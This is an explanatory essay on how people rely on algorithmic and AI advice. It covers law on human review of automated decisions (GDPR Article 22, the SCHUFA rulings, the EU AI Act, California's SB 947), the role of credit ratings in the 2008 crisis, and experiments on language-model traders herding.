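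A manager should depart further from a recommendation when she knows something it leaves out, so always giving it the same weight against her own judgement is a poor way to combine the two. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people used roughly the same weights whether or not their private information was valuable. They did better when the researchers told them which facts the algorithm had considered. An ordering program can list those facts, but with a chatbot they depend on what the manager types in each conversation.

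When managers consult chatbots secretly, their overrides also become harder to interpret. If 20 managers in a supermarket chain raise their bread orders on the same day, head office might conclude that they have all noticed new demand, and change its forecast. But if they all asked the same chatbot, the 20 overrides may contain no more information than one.

### Does a chatbot replace a colleague?

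None of these experiments measured whether managers who use chatbots ask their colleagues less. In the Nvidia experiment, the researchers prevented the ChatGPT users from talking to anyone, so it tested only what happens when a chatbot replaces colleagues. A manager might equally use a chatbot to prepare better questions for colleagues.

A company has most to lose from a manager consulting a chatbot instead of a colleague when the colleague knows something the manager doesn't. For example, a warehouse supervisor may know that a supplier has missed its last three deliveries. A chatbot can't take this into account unless somebody tells it, and the manager may not know there is anything to tell. Talking to the supervisor also lets the supervisor know that a large order is coming, in time to object or make room for it. If the manager asks only a chatbot, the supervisor doesn't find out until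 the order arrives.

Colleagues may also make people more willing to question software. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* describes a field study of drivers for a ride-hailing company, which recommended where to find passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when other drivers were doing something different. The other drivers' influence is a useful safeguard when they are right, but it can also spread bad habits.

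Chatbots should be compared with the colleagues people actually have, though. The human advisers in the lottery experiment openly challenged the other person's plan in only 3% of conversations, even though they were anonymous strangers. An employee advising her boss has more reason to keep quiet. Colleagues are also busy, and some have their own interests in the decision. A new manager may ask a chatbot a basic question she would be too embarrassed to ask anyone else, and a business owner who works alone may have no colleague to ask.

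A company can do worse overall even if a chatbot gives each manager better advice than a colleague would. Suppose five department heads forecast next year's sales and the company uses the average. If each forecast typically misses by 10% and their errors are unrelated, the average typically misses by about 4.5%, because forecasts that are too high partly offset those that are too low.

Now suppose that all five ask the same chatbot. Let s be the typical error of one forecast, measured as a standard deviation, n the number of forecasts and c the correlation between their errors. The typical error of the average is

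s × √[c + (1 − c) ÷ n].

If the chatbot reduces each department head's typical error to 8% but raises the correlation between their errors from zero to 0.5, the typical error of the average forecast rises to about 6.2%. The company's forecast gets worse even though each department head's forecast improves, and checking the forecasts one at a time would not reveal the problem.

These numbers are only an illustration, and department heads who talk to each other often already share many of their mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 before they used the chatbot, making each forecast more accurate would also make the average more accurate. A company can test this by asking each head to write down one forecast before consulting anyone and another afterwards, then comparing both sets with actual sales. If the average of the first forecasts is more accurate, the company can use that.

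## Laws that require a human decision

No law required the executives in these experiments to form their own view before following a chatbot's advice. But when an organisation makes a decision about somebody else, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker, several laws now require a person to take part or let those affected ask for human involvement. A dispute over a German woman's credit score shows how hard it is to tell when a person has really made the decision.

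### Article 22 and the refused loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

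European data protection regulators advised in 2018 that a token human review is not enough to avoid the rule, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Otherwise, a company could argue that paying someone to approve the computer's results means its decisions are not "solely" automated. By that argument, the Polish clerks who changed fewer than one result in 100 would count as having made all the decisions.

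SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks, landlords and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to, for example, repay a loan. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong.

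SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

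### How a score can be a decision

The Court of Justice read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the third condition, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

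They also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not do so because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

Under this ruling, if a bank nearly always does what the score suggests, the score falls under Article 22, even if a loan officer signs the refusal.

This is a sensible way to deal with rubber-stamping, but the evidence it depends on is hard to interpret, because a high adherence rate can mean either deference or agreement. The outcome rested on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* (Hoffmann, 2023) notes that the Court left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. A bank that wanted to keep scores outside Article 22 could tell its staff to overrule them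 more often, but the retail and hiring studies give little reason to expect that this would improve decisions.

### What followed in Germany

German courts disagreed about how much an applicant has to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 ruling in which a Bamberg court inferred from bank letters and the commercial use of scores that the claimant's score was clearly decisive, though it need not have been the only reason. That July, Munich's higher regional court was stricter, requiring a claimant to show that a company's decision in his own case had rested wholly or mainly on the score (OLG München, 2025).

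The Wiesbaden court ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain which factors and weights had produced a consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed the question of proof on 21 October 2026, in cases brought by four people who wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the judges overturned a Dresden court's rulings in the four's favour because that court had not established whether the scores had put them at a disadvantage. But the judges also made such a disadvantage easier to prove. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains that if SCHUFA sends a company someone's score and the company turns the person down soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score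 was decisive.

The presumption is fair because the applicant can't see how the bank decided, though it will sometimes be wrong, since the bank may have refused the loan because of the applicant's income. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an article on the digital-rights site Netzpolitik, welcomes the presumption but criticises the judges for granting people a full explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Someone who suspects a mistake would rather find it before applying.

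Section 37a of Germany's data protection act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, has largely answered that criticism (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge*, 2026). Anyone can ask the company that produced their score for the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential criteria, and the names of those who received the score. They don't have to show that the score has harmed them.

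The same law, Germany's response to the SCHUFA judgment, makes automated scoring easier to defend by using the second exception in Article 22, which lets national law authorise automated decisions. Scores may not draw on a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or bank transactions, among other things, and the data used must be shown to be relevant by a recognised statistical method. A person subject to a decision based on a score may contest it, give their point of view and, on request, have a human decide.

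Article 22 still applies, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint position of Germany's data protection authorities dated 26 November, still treats Article 22 as a prohibition and section 37a as an exception to it. The authorities add that section 37a alone does not entitle a company to process personal data, and that the company needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR.

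### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the conditions in which people supervise a system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. The Act does not list software that recommends rents as high-risk.

The company that develops such a system, which the Act calls the provider, must design it so that people can supervise it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse a result, and remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

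Authority and support are the most valuable items on this list, and the Polish clerks had little of either in practice. Awareness is a much weaker remedy, since BCG's consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answers even after a warning. Article 14 also doesn't address the opposite problem of people overruling correct recommendations, so an employer could follow it carefully and end up with more overrides and worse hires.

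Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to check each result, except in some uses of biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match. A bank could comply by having staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still give an applicant the right to a human decision.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review gave the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

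### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed a law on software that helps employers discipline or dismiss workers. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*). *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), a press release from the bill's sponsor, describes the 2026 law as the first of its kind in the United States. The law applies from 1 July 2027.

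Under *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system when it disciplines or dismisses someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

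The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed the decision, and whom to contact about it. The worker can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. If a case goes to court and it is clear that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it either did not rely primarily on the output or followed the rules.

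This is more precise than a bare right to a human decision, because it lists the kinds of evidence a reviewer can use. But one permitted source is the data the software already used. If a warehouse's scanners fail to record some of a worker's parcels, the software may recommend dismissing her for low output. A manager who checks the scanner records will find that they support the recommendation. He may discover the missing parcels if he asks her colleagues or looks at the loading bay, but the law lets him choose which evidence to use. It also requires him to find support for a conclusion he has already seen, which is a poor way to look for mistakes.

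Enforcement may be limited too. The penalty is $500 per violation. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of their data, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from management by algorithm in some other way.

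### Ben Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them assume a person can catch the algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence suggests people mostly can't.

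His second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A requirement for human oversight may lead an agency to adopt a doubtful algorithm that it would otherwise have rejected, because the agency expects an official to correct the errors. When the official fails to do so, the agency and the software company can blame the official.

In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a computed risk score when sentencing offenders, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The ruling relied heavily on judges' ability to weigh the score properly, which was hard to do because the company that produced it kept the details of its method secret.

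Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the system.

The cases in public offices and hiring support much of his first argument. In the hiring experiment led from the University of Washington, people copied even an obvious racial bias. But "can't" is too strong as a general rule, because car-parts merchants improved their software's forecasts and about half of Zalando's overrides seem to have been worth keeping. His second argument is plausible but harder to test, because we would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected without the promise of human oversight.

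### What else human review is for

Defenders of human review can reply that it also lets people contest a decision, in addition to catching errors. The woman in the SCHUFA case said that some of her data were wrong, and a score can't correct the data used to calculate it. Someone has to hear her evidence and decide whether she is right. A reviewer no better than SCHUFA at predicting who repays a loan can still do this well, because the applicant supplies information that SCHUFA doesn't have.

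This is a strong argument for hearing people who object, but a much weaker one for having an official approve every result, because an official who has not heard from the applicant has no new information to consider.

Human review can also make somebody responsible. A worker who loses her job can reasonably want a person to give the reasons and answer for them. Green would say that this person may just take the blame for the software, which would be true wherever the reviewer lacks time or fears her boss. This argument for review therefore holds only if the organisation stays liable for how it sets up the review. The California law partly ensures this by making the employer prove that it followed the rules.

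Organisations can also improve the review itself, for instance with reliance drills or a second reviewer who hasn't seen the score. The RealPage settlement forbids the company to discourage overrides, which removes one source of pressure to accept its recommendations. Green's proposal allows such measures, because he asks for evidence that oversight works. He and his critics mainly disagree about whether a law should require review before that evidence exists.

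### Which cases to leave to people

Experiments can help determine how to divide decisions between people and AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested which cases an AI should decide alone, which it should leave to people, and whether those people should see its prediction. In their experiment, members of the public judged whether statements were true or false and earned more for accuracy.

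For each statement, the AI estimated the probability x that it was true. The estimates were calibrated, which means that of all the statements given a probability of 70%, about 70% really were true. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the chance that a person is right after seeing x. On accuracy alone, the AI should decide whenever

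V(x) < max(x, 1 − x).

The researchers measured V(x) directly, so they did not have to work out why people responded as they did. People who saw the AI's estimate were significantly less accurate than the AI when it was confident, because they gave its prediction too little weight, but they did better when it was uncertain.

As an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the AI is 95% sure of 700 and 60% sure of the other 300, while people are right about 88% of the first group and 72% of the second. The AI alone gets 845 right (665 + 180), and people alone get 832 right (616 + 216). If the AI decides the first group and people decide the second, they get 881 right (665 + 216).

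In a second stage of the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested five arrangements.

| Who decides | Does the person see the prediction? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise a person | Yes | Best overall |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person | No | About as good |
| Always a person | Yes, as an exact probability | Best without automation |
| Always a person | Yes, as one of three levels | About as good as the exact probability |
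| Always a person | No | Significantly worse |

All five were within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy the researchers had predicted from the first stage, which is good support for their method, at least for this task.

People made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua had feared with recruiters, but seeing its prediction improved their accuracy more than the lost effort reduced it. Hiding the prediction to keep them alert therefore did not help. The shape of V(x) explains why. If people are right 72% of the time when they see 60%, and 80% of the time when they see 80%, they average 76% over equal numbers of both. Showing them 70% in all these cases would help only if they were then right more than 76% of the time. In the experiment, people were generally less accurate with the less precise figure. So if a law requires a person to decide, that person should normally see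 the prediction.

People underused the AI mainly because they were too confident in their own information, and they did not particularly distrust the AI. This suggests that telling staff how good the software is may help less than showing them how often they themselves are wrong. The warnings about automation bias that Article 14 encourages might even make this group's decisions worse.

### Should a person review every case?

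Given this result, a rule requiring human review of every case cannot be justified on grounds of accuracy. People would reconsider cases in which the AI is confident, and in those cases they replace more right answers than wrong ones. The loss may grow as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of 2026, the best arrangement would still leave a substantial though much smaller share of cases to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They did not test this on new participants, and the estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability as they did before.

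Fact-checking is also unusually well suited to automation. Each statement in the experiment had a known answer, so the researchers could check whether the AI's confidence was justified. A bank can't do this for the people it refuses, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. An AI could therefore be very sure about a group of applicants and wrong about many of them without this showing in the bank's records. Applicants, unlike the statements, also have a stake in the result and may be able to point out a mistake.

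A law could allow for this without sending every case to a person. In Germany, people have the right to request a human decision, so those who have something to add can be heard. But this only works if they ask, and patients in Medicare Advantage plans appealed fewer than one denial in ten. The law should therefore also require lenders to review a random sample of automatic refusals, and to grant a few of those loans to see whether the borrowers repay.

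California's decision to require review of each dismissal is easier to defend. An employer dismisses far fewer people than a bank scores, and colleagues and supervisors often know things that aren't in the software's data. The reviewer's only power is to stop the employer from using a recommendation to punish someone, so her mistakes keep people in their jobs. If a wrongful dismissal does much more harm than wrongly keeping a worker, she can do more good than harm even when most of the dismissals she blocks were justified. A reviewer who talks to the worker has a reasonable chance of doing more good than harm, but one who only rereads the software's data may not.

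## Credit ratings: dependence across a whole financial system

In the decades before the financial crisis of 2008, financial regulators' rules gave banks, insurers and pension funds good reasons to act on a score produced by another firm without checking it. Lawmakers who require a human decision have nearly the opposite aim, because they want somebody to look beyond the computed score.

That score was a credit rating, an agency's grade for how likely a company, government or security is to repay its debts. (Consumer scores such as SCHUFA's rate individuals in a similar way.) Ratings run from AAA, or triple-A, through AA and A to BBB, the lowest "investment grade". Traders call anything below that junk. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate subcommittee that later investigated naviHealth, says that by some accounts three firms, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, issue about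 98% of all ratings. For mortgage securities, the agencies' analysts ran statistical models and a committee decided the rating. An investor who bought because of the rating was relying on both the model and the committee.

### How ratings became part of the rules

A bank must fund part of what it owns with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Under rules US regulators adopted in 2001, the capital a bank needed for a mortgage security depended on that security's credit rating.

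| What the bank owns | Capital needed per $100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary home mortgages | $4.00 |
| Mortgage security rated AAA or AA | $1.60 |
| Mortgage security rated A | $4.00 |
| Mortgage security rated BBB | $8.00 |
| Mortgage security rated BB | $16.00 |

A bank that sold its mortgages and bought AAA securities backed by similar mortgages needed 60% less capital, whether or not its staff believed the rating.

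Ratings also determined what many investors could buy. Laws or their own mandates limited some pension funds and insurers to investment-grade or AAA securities. A fund manager could still refuse a AAA security she thought dangerous, but she could also buy one without forming an opinion and cite the rating to justify her choice if anyone asked.

Private contracts used ratings too. A firm that owes money under a contract may have to hand over collateral, which the other side keeps if the firm fails to pay. Many contracts required more collateral if an agency downgraded the firm. When the agencies downgraded the insurer AIG on 15 September 2008, it owed billions of dollars in extra collateral, and the US government rescued it the next day.

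The Financial Stability Board (2010), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, called the use of ratings in rules "hard wiring". It said this had given ratings an official "seal of approval" and reduced investors' own capacity to assess credit risk. If so, the financial system had become dependent on ratings, and investors had lost some of the skill they would need to do without them. The board did not test anyone's skill, though, and some buyers had little skill to lose because, like Amy at AccComp and unlike Sue, they had never learned the work. An executive in the mortgage industry told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, that many buyers had no history in mortgages and wanted an independent opinion.

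### How risky loans became AAA securities

Suppose two people each borrow $100, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank sells two claims on these loans. The senior claim receives the first $100 repaid, and the junior claim receives the rest. The senior claim loses money only if both borrowers default, while the junior claim loses money if either does.

Let p be each borrower's chance of default and ρ the correlation between the two defaults, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The chance that both default is

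p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Senior claim loses | Junior claim loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The expected loss on the two loans together is $20 in every row. The correlation only determines how much of that loss falls on the senior claim. So an analyst who knew the default rate exactly could still underestimate the risk of the senior claim by a factor of ten.

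Real mortgage securities involved thousands of loans and several layers of claims, called tranches, but they depended on the same assumption. Defaults caused by illness or divorce in Florida are largely unrelated to defaults in Nevada, but a nationwide fall in house prices increases defaults in both states at once.

The agencies had little evidence about the second case. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists several weaknesses in Moody's and S&P's models, including incorrect correlation assumptions and too little data on the riskier new kinds of mortgage and on periods when house prices were flat or falling. The correlation assumptions were therefore not the only mistake. If each borrower really had a 20% chance of default, the senior claim in the example would have a 4% chance of loss even if defaults were independent. Yet the agencies' own analysts told the subcommittee that they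 relied heavily on the models' output.

Few investors wanted the lower tranches, so bankers bought tranches rated mostly BBB or A from many mortgage securities and repackaged them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were also divided into tranches. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, about 80% of these CDO tranches received AAA ratings.

Suppose two BBB tranches from different pools of mortgages each have a 5% chance of loss, and the top CDO tranche loses only if both do. Its chance of loss is 0.25% if the losses are independent and 5% if they always coincide. Losses on BBB tranches were especially likely to coincide. A pool of thousands of mortgages evens out individual misfortunes, so its BBB tranche mostly loses money when something affects the whole pool, such as a national fall in house prices. That would damage the BBB tranches of other pools too.

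Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the commission that the firm had no good model for estimating the correlations between mortgage securities. Moody's instead asked its analysts to judge how closely related the securities were. A buyer who saw a precise model behind a AAA rating would not have known that the model's most important number was partly an informed guess.

### How many top ratings failed

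The commission's final report found that Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, large-scale downgrades began in July 2007, and Moody's and S&P eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings for home-mortgage securities to junk.

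A security can be downgraded from AAA to A and still repay every dollar, so the 83% figure does not mean that 83% of these securities lost money. But investors buy AAA securities because they expect almost none of them to become risky, and by that standard the ratings failed badly.

The downgrades themselves also did damage. A bank whose security fell from AAA to BB needed ten times as much capital to keep it, and a pension fund limited to investment-grade securities might have to sell. Because so many investors relied on the same few agencies, they all had a reason to sell at about the same time. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the mass downgrades triggered the collapse of the market for these securities and, according to HousingWire, called inaccurate AAA ratings "a key cause" of the crisis. That seems fair, although the borrowers would have defaulted whatever the ratings were. More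 accurate ratings would have helped mainly by discouraging investors from financing so many bad loans.

### Were the ratings wrong because issuers paid for them?

The banks that created mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The subcommittee found that accurate ratings were against the short-term financial interests of Moody's and S&P, and that analysts at both firms knew the mortgage market was becoming riskier. On this account, investors relied on biased ratings, and a better rating model would not have helped much.

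The agencies' mistakes mostly favoured the banks that paid them. If the agencies had simply been unsure about the correlation, they should sometimes have guessed too high and been too strict, so fees explain a pattern that honest error does not.

Fees are only part of the explanation, though. Companies also paid for ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those ratings held up much better. One difference is that a few large banks brought the agencies many mortgage securities, so losing one of these banks as a client would have been costly. Another is that nobody could easily check the correlation. In the two-loan example, assuming 0.1 instead of 0.3 cuts the senior claim's risk from 3.7% to 1.9%, and data from a housing boom could not show which figure was right. The fees gave the agencies a motive to choose the lower correlation, which was easy to defend without data to contradict it.

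The subcommittee also found that laws requiring some investors to hold AAA or investment-grade assets encouraged the agencies to inflate ratings. Relying on ratings therefore made them less reliable, which would not happen with a thermometer or a weather forecast.

### Did the buyers know?

Some investors understood the danger, and a few hedge funds made fortunes by betting against mortgage securities. Others may have suspected that a AAA mortgage security was riskier than a AAA company bond and bought it anyway. Suppose the bond pays 5% a year, the mortgage security pays 5.3%, and the rules treat them alike. A manager whose employer compares her returns with other managers' every year has a good reason to buy the mortgage security, even if she doubts its rating.

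Like the Polish job-centre clerks who feared trouble from their supervisors, she would have a reason to accept a result she doubted.

But many buyers seem to have trusted the ratings. Senator Carl Levin said in a statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that even sophisticated investors such as pension funds, insurers and university endowments had relied on them. Levin led the investigation and was presenting its case, so his statement is not independent evidence. The banks' behaviour is more persuasive. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept billions of dollars of top-rated CDO tranches and lost heavily on them, which is hard to explain if their managers knew what the tranches were worth. Individual traders may have known this but cared more about their bonuses.

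The purchases alone do not show how many buyers were deceived and how many knew the ratings were unreliable but bought anyway. The difference matters because teaching buyers to assess mortgages helps only those who would act on what they learned.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

In July 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. Section 939A required federal agencies to find, within a year, every regulation that relied on credit ratings, and to replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. In October the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) called on regulators everywhere to do something similar and to get investors to assess credit themselves. ("CRA" stands for credit rating agency.) The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the principles that November.

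US regulators did remove ratings from many rules. National banks, for instance, must now judge for themselves whether the issuer of a bond can adequately meet its commitments, although they may consult ratings while doing so. For the capital that banks hold against mortgage securities, regulators replaced ratings with a formula. Let K be the capital required for the underlying loans, as a share of their value, and W the share of those loans that are seriously overdue or in default. The formula begins with

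(1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W.

If K is 4%, this gives 4% when no loans are in trouble and 13.2% when a fifth of them are. A further step adjusts the result for how early the security's holders get paid.

Nobody's fee depends on this formula, and its result changes when borrowers stop paying. But banks all use the same formula, and they can apply it as mechanically as they once looked up a rating. It ended this rule's dependence on rating agencies without requiring anyone to use more judgement.

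States regulate American insurers, so section 939A did not apply to them, but in 2009 the state regulators' association hired PIMCO, an investment firm, to model the losses on insurers' home-mortgage securities. This avoided the conflict of interest over fees, because the banks that created the securities did not pay PIMCO. It also made the capital that insurers had to hold against these securities depend on one outside firm's model instead of ratings from several agencies.

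International standards still let countries use ratings to set bank capital, and most do. Section 939A did not cover private investment mandates or collateral contracts. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Paper No. 9* (2011) treated these contracts and market practices as a problem separate from regulation. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank had barely changed the system in which issuers pay for their own ratings, and that the Senate subcommittee wanted the US Securities and Exchange Commission to rank agencies by accuracy.

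### Why in-house judgement was hard to rebuild

The Financial Stability Board agreed a timetable for further changes in October 2012 and began reviewing countries' progress the following April. The first results appeared that August, according to UNSW's *FSB publishes progress report on credit rating agency ratings* (2013). Investment Executive reported that the board told regulators to speed up but acknowledged that alternatives to ratings were hard to find. Banking Day's *Australia ticks FSB principles on rating agencies* describes the board's final review. By then, the G20 had also asked countries to move faster.

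Cost is one obstacle. If a small team of credit analysts costs $300,000 a year, a fund with $10 billion in bonds pays 0.003% of its assets for them. A fund with $50 million pays 0.6%, which could be a large part of the extra return it earns from owning riskier bonds. Relying on an agency is sensible for the smaller fund, provided the agency is competent and honest.

A bank's own judgement can also be biased. If a bank can hold less capital when it rates its assets as safe, it has much the same motive to be lenient as a rating agency paid by the issuer. Regulators therefore have to check the bank's judgement, which is difficult if every bank uses a different method.

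Firms also need a shared measure when they write a contract in which the amount of collateral depends on one firm's financial health. Neither will want to rely on the other's opinion, even if both have excellent analysts. An outside rating solves this problem.

For these reasons, removing every rating was probably never realistic. A more modest goal would be to ensure that large investors can assess what they buy, and that a single downgrade does not force many of them to sell at once. For example, a rule that raised capital requirements gradually as a rating fell would still rely on ratings but avoid the jump from $1.60 to $16.

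### Common AI models and suppliers

Regulators now worry that AI could create a similar dependence. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) identifies two risks. The first is that financial firms may rely on a few suppliers, some of which provide both the AI models and the computers that run them. If one supplier fails, many firms could lose a service at the same time. The second is that firms using similar models or data may make similar decisions, and so similar mistakes, even when every system is working normally. Having a second supplier protects against the first risk, but it protects against the second only if that supplier's model makes different mistakes.

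Regulators know least about the second risk. The board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that few collected any data on whether AI was making firms' decisions more alike. Fewer than half gathered data on AI every year, and none more often. Even counting the firms that use an outside model is hard, because some modify the model and report it as their own. The board also found that firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently using it little for critical work.

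The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warned that common weaknesses in AI models could lead many firms to misprice credit, as the rating agencies' models had done. It added that AI trading systems might take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis. However, the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* noted little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as lending, insurance underwriting or trading. Firms considered these systems too hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

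Credit ratings had been part of the rules for decades by the time they failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Advanced AI is not yet that entrenched, so regulators can still act before firms find it hard to do without. Some British politicians think regulators are acting too slowly. Parliament had given the authorities powers over suppliers that are critical to the financial system, but according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the authorities had not used them by April. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions on which suppliers to cover before the end of the year.

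### Do language models follow the crowd?

AI traders from different suppliers might still make the same trades by copying one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this at the US Federal Reserve by repeating an experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

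In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can also see the price and what earlier traders did. A trader herds if she follows the majority regardless of her own signal. In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so herding is never profitable. In the other, the price reacts slowly, so herding is sometimes profitable.

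| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Price reflects earlier trades: followed own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price reflects earlier trades: same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price reacts slowly: followed own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price reacts slowly: same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

In most of the remaining cases, the trader declined to trade on one signal or both. The language models never herded in either version. When they ignored their signal, they traded against the majority. But individual models varied widely around these averages. When the price reflected earlier trades, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 only 37%, according to slides that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June.

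The models avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 30 on average if its signal was bad, so it would sell. But it ignored the information in the earlier trades. Given those trades, the asset was worth 83 on average, and selling it at 62 would lose about 21. When the price reacted slowly, herding would have been the best choice in 37% of the models' decisions. The professionals also missed most of their opportunities to herd.

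A trading firm would want to correct this mistake. After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of their decisions in the slow-price version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that herding increases the danger of extreme losses whether or not it is sensible for each trader. Firms could therefore make markets less stable by making their own AI more profitable.

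Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's reliance on private information could make traders' reactions more varied. But each trader in the experiment received a separate signal. If eight firms give the same news report to the same model, they may all receive the same forecast, treat it as private information and buy at the same time. Hansen and Lee did not set out to study this problem.

Other experiments are less reassuring about AI's rationality. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models trading in a simulated market expected recent price trends to continue. Like many human investors, they also tended to sell investments that had gained value and keep those that had lost it. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that markets with language-model traders could behave in many different ways, making it hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

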